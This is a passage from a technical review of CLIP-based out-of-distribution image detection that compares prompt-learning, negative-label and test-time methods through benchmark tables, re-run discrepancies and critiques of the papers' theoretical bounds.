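For example, if there were only four products, 0.20, 0.12, −0.01 and −0.05, the similarity would be 0.26. Keeping the top half would raise it to 0.32, because the discarded numbers counted against the match. The total loss is

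$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EBM}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}}+\lambda_0\exp\Bigl(\overline{E_{\text{masked}}-E_{\text{full}}}\Bigr),$$

where the bar denotes an average over the training images and EBM stands for energy-based bound maximization. The second term rewards class texts that match the masked feature more strongly than the full one. Only the context vectors change, and the method uses no surrogate outliers.

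Zhu and colleagues give two theoretical reasons for this loss. Under certain conditions, lowering the second term raises a lower bound on ΔEnergy for known classes. Lowering it also makes the curvature of the classification loss similar for masked and full features, which earlier research links to better accuracy in new styles. The second argument assumes that masking changes the image feature only slightly, which is questionable when the mask removes about half of the feature's numbers.

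### Refusal under covariate shift

For their main test, Zhu and colleagues randomly choose 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and treat the other 60% as OOD. Images of the known classes come from four datasets with shifted distributions: ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renderings), ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) and ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers). The detector therefore has to accept a sketch of a known dog breed and reject an ordinary photograph of an unknown one.

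Detecting OOD images when the known classes are shifted is hard even without tuning. Zero-shot MCM has an FPR95 of 53.34% when the known classes appear in ordinary photographs and 70.30% when they appear in the shifted collections. ΔEnergy lowers these figures to 46.40% and 67.16%. Under shift, its AUROC is 78.68%, three points above MCM's but practically the same as the 78.64% of the plain largest softmax probability. CSP, the zero-shot score that did well on the standard benchmark, accepts 79.76% of the OOD images here. Zero-shot methods can therefore also specialise in easy OOD collections.

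After tuning on 16 images per class, the results under shift are as follows:

| Method and score | Accuracy, ordinary photographs (%) | Accuracy, shifted images (%) | FPR95 / AUROC, shifted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp, MCM | 82.11 | 61.36 | 73.15 / 72.94 |
| CoCoOp, MCM | 81.59 | 62.58 | 70.30 / 76.38 |
| LoCoOp, GL-MCM | 82.14 | 61.18 | 74.33 / 70.03 |
| NegPrompt, GL-MCM | 81.46 | 60.39 | 86.66 / 60.86 |
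| GalLoP, GL-MCM | 84.51 | 61.75 | 91.17 / 56.97 |
| EBM, ΔEnergy | 81.52 | 63.28 | 65.90 / 81.90 |

LoCoOp, NegPrompt and GalLoP all detect out-of-distribution images less well than zero-shot MCM. GalLoP classifies ordinary photographs best, but its detection AUROC is not far above chance. Its learned matrix may be partly responsible for the low AUROC, since Kizaroğlu and colleagues found that a similar matrix made detection worse.

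Two problems with the set-up weaken the comparison with zero-shot CLIP. The zero-shot results come from OpenCLIP weights, and Zhu and colleagues don't say whether the tuned methods started from the same weights. They also scored LoCoOp, NegPrompt and GalLoP with GL-MCM but give no zero-shot GL-MCM result for this test. GL-MCM's local term may work poorly on sketches or similar classes, whatever the prompt. The standard form of GL-MCM would also leave out the negative texts that NegPrompt relies on.

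The headline claim of a 10 to 25 point AUROC advantage matches EBM's lead over these three methods. EBM leads CoCoOp by 5.5 points and zero-shot CLIP with ΔEnergy by 3.2 points. If the weights are the same, the 3.2-point lead is the best available estimate of what the training adds.

### Better classification with worse refusal

A second test separates classification from refusal more clearly. It uses PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, and VLCS, which combines photographs of five classes from four sources. Zhu and colleagues trained on three styles or sources and tested on the fourth. The OOD images came from collections of textures, dishes and everyday objects, without the overlapping classes:

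| Method | Accuracy on PACS (%) | Accuracy on VLCS (%) | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, MCM | 96.1 | 75.1 | 27.2 |
| Zero-shot, ΔEnergy | 96.1 | 75.1 | 25.5 |
| CoOp | 96.3 | 78.3 | 24.0 |
| CoCoOp | 96.8 | 78.9 | 26.5 |
| LoCoOp | 96.5 | 76.3 | 35.2 |
| NegPrompt | 97.1 | 77.8 | 36.9 |
| GalLoP | 96.9 | 81.3 | 29.0 |
| EBM, MCM | 97.2 | 81.7 | 22.2 |
| EBM, ΔEnergy | 97.2 | 81.7 | 21.0 |

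All the tuned methods in the table classify the unseen style at least as well as zero-shot CLIP, but LoCoOp, NegPrompt and GalLoP accept more OOD images than it does. A user who checks only accuracy in a new style can therefore see an improvement even when tuning has made the model worse at rejecting OOD images.

CoOp, which trains without outliers, has a lower FPR95 here than the zero-shot detector with either score, so the harm doesn't come from prompt learning itself. It may come from training on outliers that LoCoOp selects by ranking only five or seven classes, or from the local score. With MCM, EBM training lowers the zero-shot FPR95 by five points, and switching the score to ΔEnergy lowers it by just over one more, so most of the improvement on this test comes from the training.

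Even when the reported FPR95 and AUROC are good, they don't show how many shifted images of known classes a detector would reject in practice. Zhu and colleagues compute FPR95 at the threshold that accepts 95% of the shifted images, but a user would normally set the threshold on ordinary photographs, before any sketches arrive. If sketches of known classes score lower than those photographs, that threshold would reject more than 5% of the sketches.

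## How much of the reported gain survives comparison

With 16 images per class, LoCoOp accepts 28.66% of the OOD images at the usual threshold, while zero-shot MCM accepts 42.82%. LoCoOp's use of background patches accounts for only a small part of this 14-point difference. Its result also benefits from the GL-MCM score, which needs no training, and from the ordinary prompt learning that CoOp already does.

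### Splitting LoCoOp's gain

Miyai and colleagues tested both scores with and without training, so their own results show what each step adds:

| Step | FPR95 (%) | Change | AUROC (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP with MCM | 42.82 | – | 90.76 | – |
| Switch the score to GL-MCM | 35.47 | −7.35 | 90.83 | +0.07 |
| Train the prompt with CoOp | 30.67 | −4.80 | 91.82 | +0.99 |
| Add the background term (LoCoOp) | 28.66 | −2.01 | 93.52 | +1.70 |

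The change of score accounts for more of the improvement in FPR95 than the background term does (52% against 14%), but for much less of the improvement in AUROC (under 3% against 62%). GL-MCM's loss on Textures cancels most of its AUROC gain on the other datasets.

How the gain divides among the steps also depends on their order. If the switch from MCM to GL-MCM comes last, prompt learning lowers FPR95 by 5.99 points, the background term by 2.85 and the switch by 5.32. The corresponding AUROC gains are 1.17, 0.76 and 0.83 points. The background term adds more than twice as much AUROC with GL-MCM as with MCM. This makes sense because GL-MCM scores individual patches, and LoCoOp also trains the class texts on individual patches.

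With one image per class, CoOp does slightly worse than zero-shot GL-MCM, so LoCoOp's two-point improvement in FPR95 there depends entirely on the background term.

Longer training doesn't explain LoCoOp's advantage over CoOp. LoCoOp trains more slowly, so Miyai and colleagues also trained CoOp for 70 epochs instead of 50, and CoOp's results didn't change.

Later re-runs support the AUROC gain better than the FPR95 gain. Li and colleagues' runs already suggested this. In Sayem and Ibrahim's runs, LoCoOp improves on CoOp by 1.6 points in AUROC but only 0.9 points in FPR95, and the latter is within the variation between runs.

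The comparison with full training also changes when both sides use the same score. NPOS, the best of the fully trained detectors, has a published FPR95 of 37.93%, but Miyai and colleagues got 42.20% when they reproduced it. Scoring their reproduction with GL-MCM lowered this to 36.86%, which is still about three points higher than one-shot LoCoOp's FPR95.

### Re-runs of NegPrompt and LSN

Yu and colleagues ran the main few-shot methods themselves, with several trials each, for their comparison with SCT. The last column gives results from the methods' own papers, with 16 images per class for CoOp, LoCoOp and NegPrompt, and four for ID-like:

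| Method | Re-run, 1 image: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | Re-run, 16 images: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | Published: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 42.38 ± 1.92 / 90.63 ± 0.38 | 35.09 ± 1.60 / 91.99 ± 0.42 | 36.83 / 91.93 (MCM) |
| LoCoOp | 34.94 ± 0.65 / 91.75 ± 0.23 | 29.47 ± 0.29 / 93.10 ± 0.03 | 28.66 / 93.52 |
| ID-like | 34.72 ± 0.80 / 91.67 ± 0.07 | 32.12 ± 1.09 / 92.14 ± 0.01 | 30.07 / 93.68 |
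| NegPrompt | 62.08 ± 3.71 / 81.13 ± 1.78 | 37.34 ± 1.41 / 90.57 ± 0.59 | 23.01 / 94.81 |
| LSN | 51.47 ± 1.53 / 87.84 ± 0.58 | 39.58 ± 0.73 / 91.53 ± 0.09 | 30.22 / 92.96 |

(The CoOp figures in the last column come from the LoCoOp paper, because CoOp's own paper tests only classification.)

LoCoOp's reported result holds up well in re-runs, but those of NegPrompt and LSN don't. With one image per class, both are much worse than zero-shot MCM, which has an FPR95 of 42.61% in the same paper. With sixteen, both are still worse than zero-shot GL-MCM (35.06%). NegPrompt's published figures would make it one of the best 16-shot methods, but if the re-runs are right, a user would do better with zero-shot GL-MCM.

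Having only one training image per class can explain the poor one-shot results. LSN, for example, has to learn three separate contexts for each class from that one image. Both methods classify with CoOp's positive prompt, whose one-shot accuracy was a normal 68.83%, so the failure must come from the negative prompts or from how the score uses them.

A difference in the number of shots can't explain the gap between NegPrompt's 16-shot result and the published figure, which also uses 16 shots. Random variation can't explain it either, since the gap is 14 points and the standard deviation is 1.4.

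For both NegPrompt and LSN, the gap between published and re-run results is largest on iNaturalist. *Respecting Modality Gap* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lists the published results for each collection. NegPrompt's FPR95 on iNaturalist is 6.32% as published and 37.79% in the re-run, a gap of 31 points, compared with eight or nine on the other three collections. LSN's gap is 15 points on iNaturalist and seven or eight elsewhere. Something in the set-up seems to affect iNaturalist's plant photographs in particular.

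Different CLIP weights are one possible explanation. NegPrompt's published results come from weights trained on LAION-2B. Yu and colleagues probably used OpenAI's weights, because their zero-shot GL-MCM result on iNaturalist (15.16%) is almost the same as the one Miyai and colleagues got with OpenAI's (15.18%).

The training procedure could also explain the difference. NegPrompt is sensitive to it, as training both kinds of prompt in one stage failed in its own ablation. For LSN, the base method also differs, because the published figure is for LSN with CoCoOp, whereas Yu and colleagues combined it with LoCoOp. LSN raised LoCoOp's FPR95 by ten points in their test but lowered CoOp's by seven in its own paper. Running the original code with both sets of weights would be the most direct way to find the cause.

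Yu and colleagues state that they test with GL-MCM, but the CoOp results in their table look like MCM results. Their 16-shot FPR95 for CoOp on iNaturalist is 28.25%, close to the 28.00% that Miyai and colleagues report for CoOp with MCM and far from the 14.60% they report with GL-MCM. If Yu and colleagues did score CoOp with MCM, most of LoCoOp's 5.6-point lead over CoOp in that table comes from the difference in scoring method.

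### Choosing settings without OOD images

The few-shot protocol allows no OOD images in training, but each method still has settings to choose. For LoCoOp these are the rank cutoff K and the weight λ. A user can estimate K from the number of similar classes on the list, but λ has no comparable rule.

Miyai and colleagues show how both settings affect FPR95 and AUROC on the same four OOD collections they use for their main results. LoCoOp beat CoOp at every λ they tried below 1, so its advantage doesn't depend on choosing a particular one of those values, but the choice can affect the size of the gain.

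SCT's settings vary more. Yu and colleagues set λ twice as high with one image per class as with sixteen. In the version of SCT that uses power functions, the exponent is 0.5 with one image and 4 with sixteen. A user who has only labelled ID images has no obvious way to choose these values.

Picking the best result on the test collections can produce an apparent gain even when no setting is better than another. If five settings are equally good and FPR95 varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of the five will look about 1.2 points better than the average. Several reported gains in this field are about that large.

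An alternative that follows the protocol is to hold out some of the listed classes. For example, one could train on 900 ImageNet classes, choose λ by how well the detector rejects images from the other 100, and then retrain on all 1,000. The held-out classes would resemble the training classes more than plants or textures do, so this would favour settings that work on near-OOD images, which may be better for many users.

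### Negative words instead of labelled images

NegLabel, a zero-shot method from 2024, needs no training images at all. It takes 10,000 words from sources such as WordNet, a large English lexical database, choosing words whose meanings are far from every class on the user's list. It then adds them to the list as negative labels. The score is the share of the softmax that goes to the real classes:

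$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x)=\frac{\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\text{sim}(f,g_m)/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{M}e^{\text{sim}(f,g_m)/\tau}+\sum_{l=1}^{10{,}000}e^{\text{sim}(f,\bar g_l)/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.01,$$

where ḡ_l is the text embedding of negative word l. ID-like uses the same kind of score, but learns its 100 outlier texts from crops.

Suppose a photograph of a fern has a similarity of 0.24 to the best-matching class and 0.29 to the negative word "fern". If we ignore all other texts, the score is 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007, and the detector rejects the image. If the closest negative word had a similarity of only 0.20, the score would be 0.98. The method therefore depends on having a negative word close to each out-of-distribution image.

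Zeng and colleagues compared Local-Prompt with NegLabel on the standard benchmark:

| OOD set | NegLabel: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | Local-Prompt with LoCoOp's prompts: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.91 / 99.49 | 8.63 / 98.07 |
| SUN | 20.53 / 95.49 | 23.23 / 95.12 |
| Places | 35.59 / 91.64 | 31.74 / 92.42 |
| Textures | 43.56 / 90.22 | 34.50 / 92.29 |
| Average | 25.40 / 94.21 | 24.52 / 94.48 |

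The Local-Prompt paper concludes that its method does better on average than NegLabel without using any outliers. The comparison labels the method Local-Prompt, but the figures are for Local-Prompt combined with LoCoOp's trained global prompts. This combination, trained on 16,000 labelled photographs, improves FPR95 by less than one point over NegLabel, which uses a list of words instead. Local-Prompt alone has an FPR95 of 28.27% and an AUROC of 93.58%, both worse than NegLabel's.

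Zeng and colleagues object that NegLabel uses real information about outliers, whereas a detector may meet endless categories in practice. The iNaturalist results partly support this objection. The test images are of plants, which have many English names, and NegLabel accepts fewer than 2% of the images as familiar. It does worse on Textures, perhaps because surfaces are harder to name. But a user can apply NegLabel without knowing what the unfamiliar images will be, so the words it uses don't give it an unfair advantage in practice.

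Later work has improved on the original words. NegRefine and DNM, which also use negative labels, have FPR95s of 22.01% and 22.33%. CSP reaches 17.51%, better than the published 16-shot result of every prompt-learning method covered so far.

### Learning from the test images

Two methods published in 2026 get much lower error rates by adjusting the detector while it is in use. Neither needs labelled images, and the main results for both use ViT-B/16.

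Hu and colleagues start with NegLabel's class texts and negative words and then treat these embeddings as vectors that can move. For each test image, the method works as follows:

1. NegLabel scores the image. A score of at least 0.95 marks it as familiar, and a score of at most 0.05 marks it as unfamiliar. Images in between change nothing.
2. A familiar image adjusts the class vectors, and an unfamiliar one adjusts the negative vectors. The class probabilities from CLIP's original texts serve as a substitute for labels.
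3. The detector computes the same share as NegLabel, but with the adjusted vectors.

The adjustments become smaller as more images arrive. Over ten runs, FPR95 averaged 12.79% and AUROC 97.75%.

Hu and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that every prompt-learning method is limited. They show that the best vector for a class is a weighted sum of image features, but a text embedding usually has a part that no such sum can reproduce. They call this part the modality gap and conclude that better prompts can't close it.

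However, the theorem may have little relevance to real data. Its lower bound on the gap is zero when the image features span the whole space. CLIP's space has 512 dimensions, so 512 independent features are enough to span it, and ImageNet's validation set alone has 50,000 images. Unless all CLIP image features lie in a smaller subspace, the bound doesn't rule out a good prompt.

In *TTL*, Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026) apply prompt learning to the test images. Their method gives each listed class a second prompt, which starts as "a photo of a {label}" and has trainable context vectors. An existing detector provisionally sorts each batch of test images into familiar and unfamiliar. Training then increases the similarity between the second prompts and the images sorted as unfamiliar.

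Some of the images that TTL (Test-time Textual Learning) sorts as unfamiliar will be familiar. It therefore divides the unfamiliar group again and trains the prompts to match the less certain images less closely. It also stores the most useful text embeddings from earlier batches so that later batches don't overwrite them. Its FPR95 is 12.46% and its AUROC is 97.29%.

These figures aren't directly comparable with few-shot results, because TTL learns from the OOD test images themselves, which the few-shot protocol forbids. Ye and colleagues mark TTL as needing no extra resources, but by "resources" they mean language models, outside images and outside words. If the test images include thousands of plants, the detector has many chances to learn what plants look like. An organisation that meets one OOD image a month would gain much less.

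TTL sorts images by choosing the score threshold that splits them into two groups with as little variation in score within each as possible. This produces two groups even when every image is in-distribution, and TTL then trains on the lower-scoring group as if it were OOD. Dividing the images into certain and uncertain ones may reduce this error. A test with very few or no OOD images would show by how much.

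### FA among the 2026 methods

Ye and colleagues put forced prompt learning (FA) in the same table as the newer methods. The following comparison combines their figures with those of Hu and colleagues, Yu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues, all with ViT-B/16:

| Method | Labelled images | Negative words | Learns from test images | FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot GL-MCM | no | no | no | 35.04 / 90.90 |
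| LoCoOp | yes | no | no | 28.66 / 93.52 |
| FA | yes | no | no | 25.75 / 93.78 |
| NegLabel | no | yes | no | 25.40 / 94.21 |
| OSPCoOp | yes | no | no | 25.13 / 94.75 |
| Local-Prompt with LoCoOp | yes | no | no | 24.52 / 94.48 |
| NegLabel with SCT | yes | yes | no | 22.34 / 94.78 |
| MoFE | yes | no | no | 20.02 / 94.89 |
| CSP | no | yes | no | 17.51 / 95.76 |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel | no | yes | yes | 18.92 / 96.66 |
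| Hu and colleagues | no | yes | yes | 12.79 / 97.75 |
| TTL | no | no | yes | 12.46 / 97.29 |

MoFE is another method that trains on images of the listed classes. AdaNeg is an earlier test-time method that builds negative examples from stored test images.

FA ranks in the middle of the compared methods. Its FPR95 is about three points lower than LoCoOp's, and it doesn't need the segmentation and inpainting models that OSPCoOp uses. Its AUROC is barely higher than LoCoOp's and lower than NegLabel's. Relative to LoCoOp, FA does best on Textures, where its FPR95 is 30.50% compared with 42.28%, and worst on SUN, where it is 28.83% compared with 23.44%. Li and colleagues' re-run of FA gave an average FPR95 of 27.31%, so its lead over LoCoOp may be closer to two or three points, compared with nine over CoOp with MCM.

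Small differences in this table mean little, because the papers report slightly different results even for methods that need no training. NegLabel, for example, has an FPR95 of 25.40% in one paper and 26.10% in another. The gap is much larger for ID-like, which Ye and colleagues list at 41.17%, nine points worse than the 16-shot re-run by Yu and colleagues.

### When labelled images still help

The two approaches can be combined. Yu and colleagues computed NegLabel's score using prompts that were trained with SCT on 16 labelled images per class, which lowered FPR95 from 25.40% to 22.34%. FPR95 fell by three to five points each on SUN, Places and Textures, where the negative words had left the most errors, and stayed at about 2% on iNaturalist.

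Hu and colleagues found something similar with prompts from LAPT, which trains on images it collects automatically. The learned prompts lowered FPR95 by 1.1 points for NegLabel and by 2.6 points for both AdaNeg and their own method, which reached 10.16%. Prompt learning still improves much stronger detectors, but by less than the five to seven points that CoOp and LoCoOp gain over zero-shot GL-MCM.

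Labelled images have two other benefits that the benchmark average doesn't capture. They improve classification by four to eight points on ImageNet, whereas negative words don't change it. They also help when class names describe the images poorly. On EuroSAT's satellite images, for example, FA turned a nearly useless detector into a fairly good one. These papers don't report EuroSAT results for NegLabel or the test-time methods, so it is unclear whether those methods would do as well.

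### Fusing tuned and frozen CLIP

Tuning prompts can weaken CLIP's zero-shot ability. In *Beyond Raw Similarity*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026) keep both the tuned and zero-shot versions and add their similarities. Their method, MM-Log, trains on a few labelled images per class and uses no outliers or negative prompts. It adapts the image features as well as the prompt, so it goes beyond prompt learning.

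Let f₀ and g₀ be the frozen image feature and class text, and f_a and g_a the adapted ones. For each class, the fused similarity is

$$s=f_0\cdot g_0+f_0\cdot g_a+f_a\cdot g_0+f_a\cdot g_a.$$

Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to this sum, and the detector computes an energy score from it.

Suppose an image of a dog (a listed class) and an image of a wolf (an unlisted class) both have an adapted similarity of 0.40 to "dog", so the adapted model can't separate them. If the other three similarities are 0.28, 0.32 and 0.31 for the dog and 0.20, 0.22 and 0.21 for the wolf, all four sum to 1.31 for the dog and 1.03 for the wolf. The frozen features can separate the two images this way only when zero-shot CLIP already matches the dog image to "dog" better than it matches the wolf image.

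Tamang and colleagues prove that disagreement between the two versions limits the score. If adaptation rotates the image or text feature by an angle δ, the sum can't exceed 4 cos(δ/2). This limit hardly matters at similarities like those in the example, because a rotation of 90 degrees still allows a sum of 2.83, and it would take about 140 degrees to rule out the dog's 1.31. The intuition about cross-checking is sound, but the bound doesn't show that cross-checking works.

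MM-Log reportedly outperforms strong CLIP-based detectors on ordinary tests and on hard ones, including near-OOD. The idea behind it also fits earlier results, since Local-Prompt keeps the hand-written global texts in its score and avoids LoCoOp's losses on short lists of similar classes.

### Other encoders

Nearly all of these results come from ViT-B/16, but the main pattern holds for other versions of CLIP. With ResNet-50 and 16 images per class, Miyai and colleagues report an FPR95 of 49.66% for zero-shot MCM, 42.22% for GL-MCM, 38.27% for CoOp and 34.45% for LoCoOp. Changing the score from MCM to GL-MCM again lowers FPR95 the most, by 7.4 points. LoCoOp's background term lowers it by 3.8 points, almost twice as much as with ViT-B/16, and raises AUROC by 1.5 points.

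Hu and colleagues tested NegLabel and their own method with five versions of CLIP. LoCoOp's figures, where available, use GL-MCM:

| Encoder | LoCoOp, 16 images: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | NegLabel: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | Hu and colleagues: FPR95 / AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.45 / 91.95 | 30.70 / 92.97 | 15.88 / 97.09 |
| ViT-B/32 | – | 27.92 / 93.67 | 15.11 / 97.28 |
| ViT-B/16 | 28.66 / 93.52 | 25.40 / 94.21 | 12.79 / 97.75 |
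| ViT-L/14 | – | 24.81 / 94.47 | 12.12 / 98.34 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | – | 24.03 / 94.78 | 11.21 / 98.61 |

NegLabel leads LoCoOp by three to four points on both encoders where the two can be compared. Moving from ViT-B/16 to the much larger ViT-L/14 lowers NegLabel's FPR95 by only 0.6 points, so the choice of method matters far more than encoder size.

Yu and colleagues also tested SCT with several CLIP encoders without changing its settings. SCT outperformed LoCoOp with each encoder, and both methods did better with larger encoders.

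All of these encoders come from the CLIP family. Miyai and colleagues warn that LoCoOp would be hard to use with an image encoder whose patch features don't match text. NegLabel compares only whole images with words, so it doesn't have this restriction.
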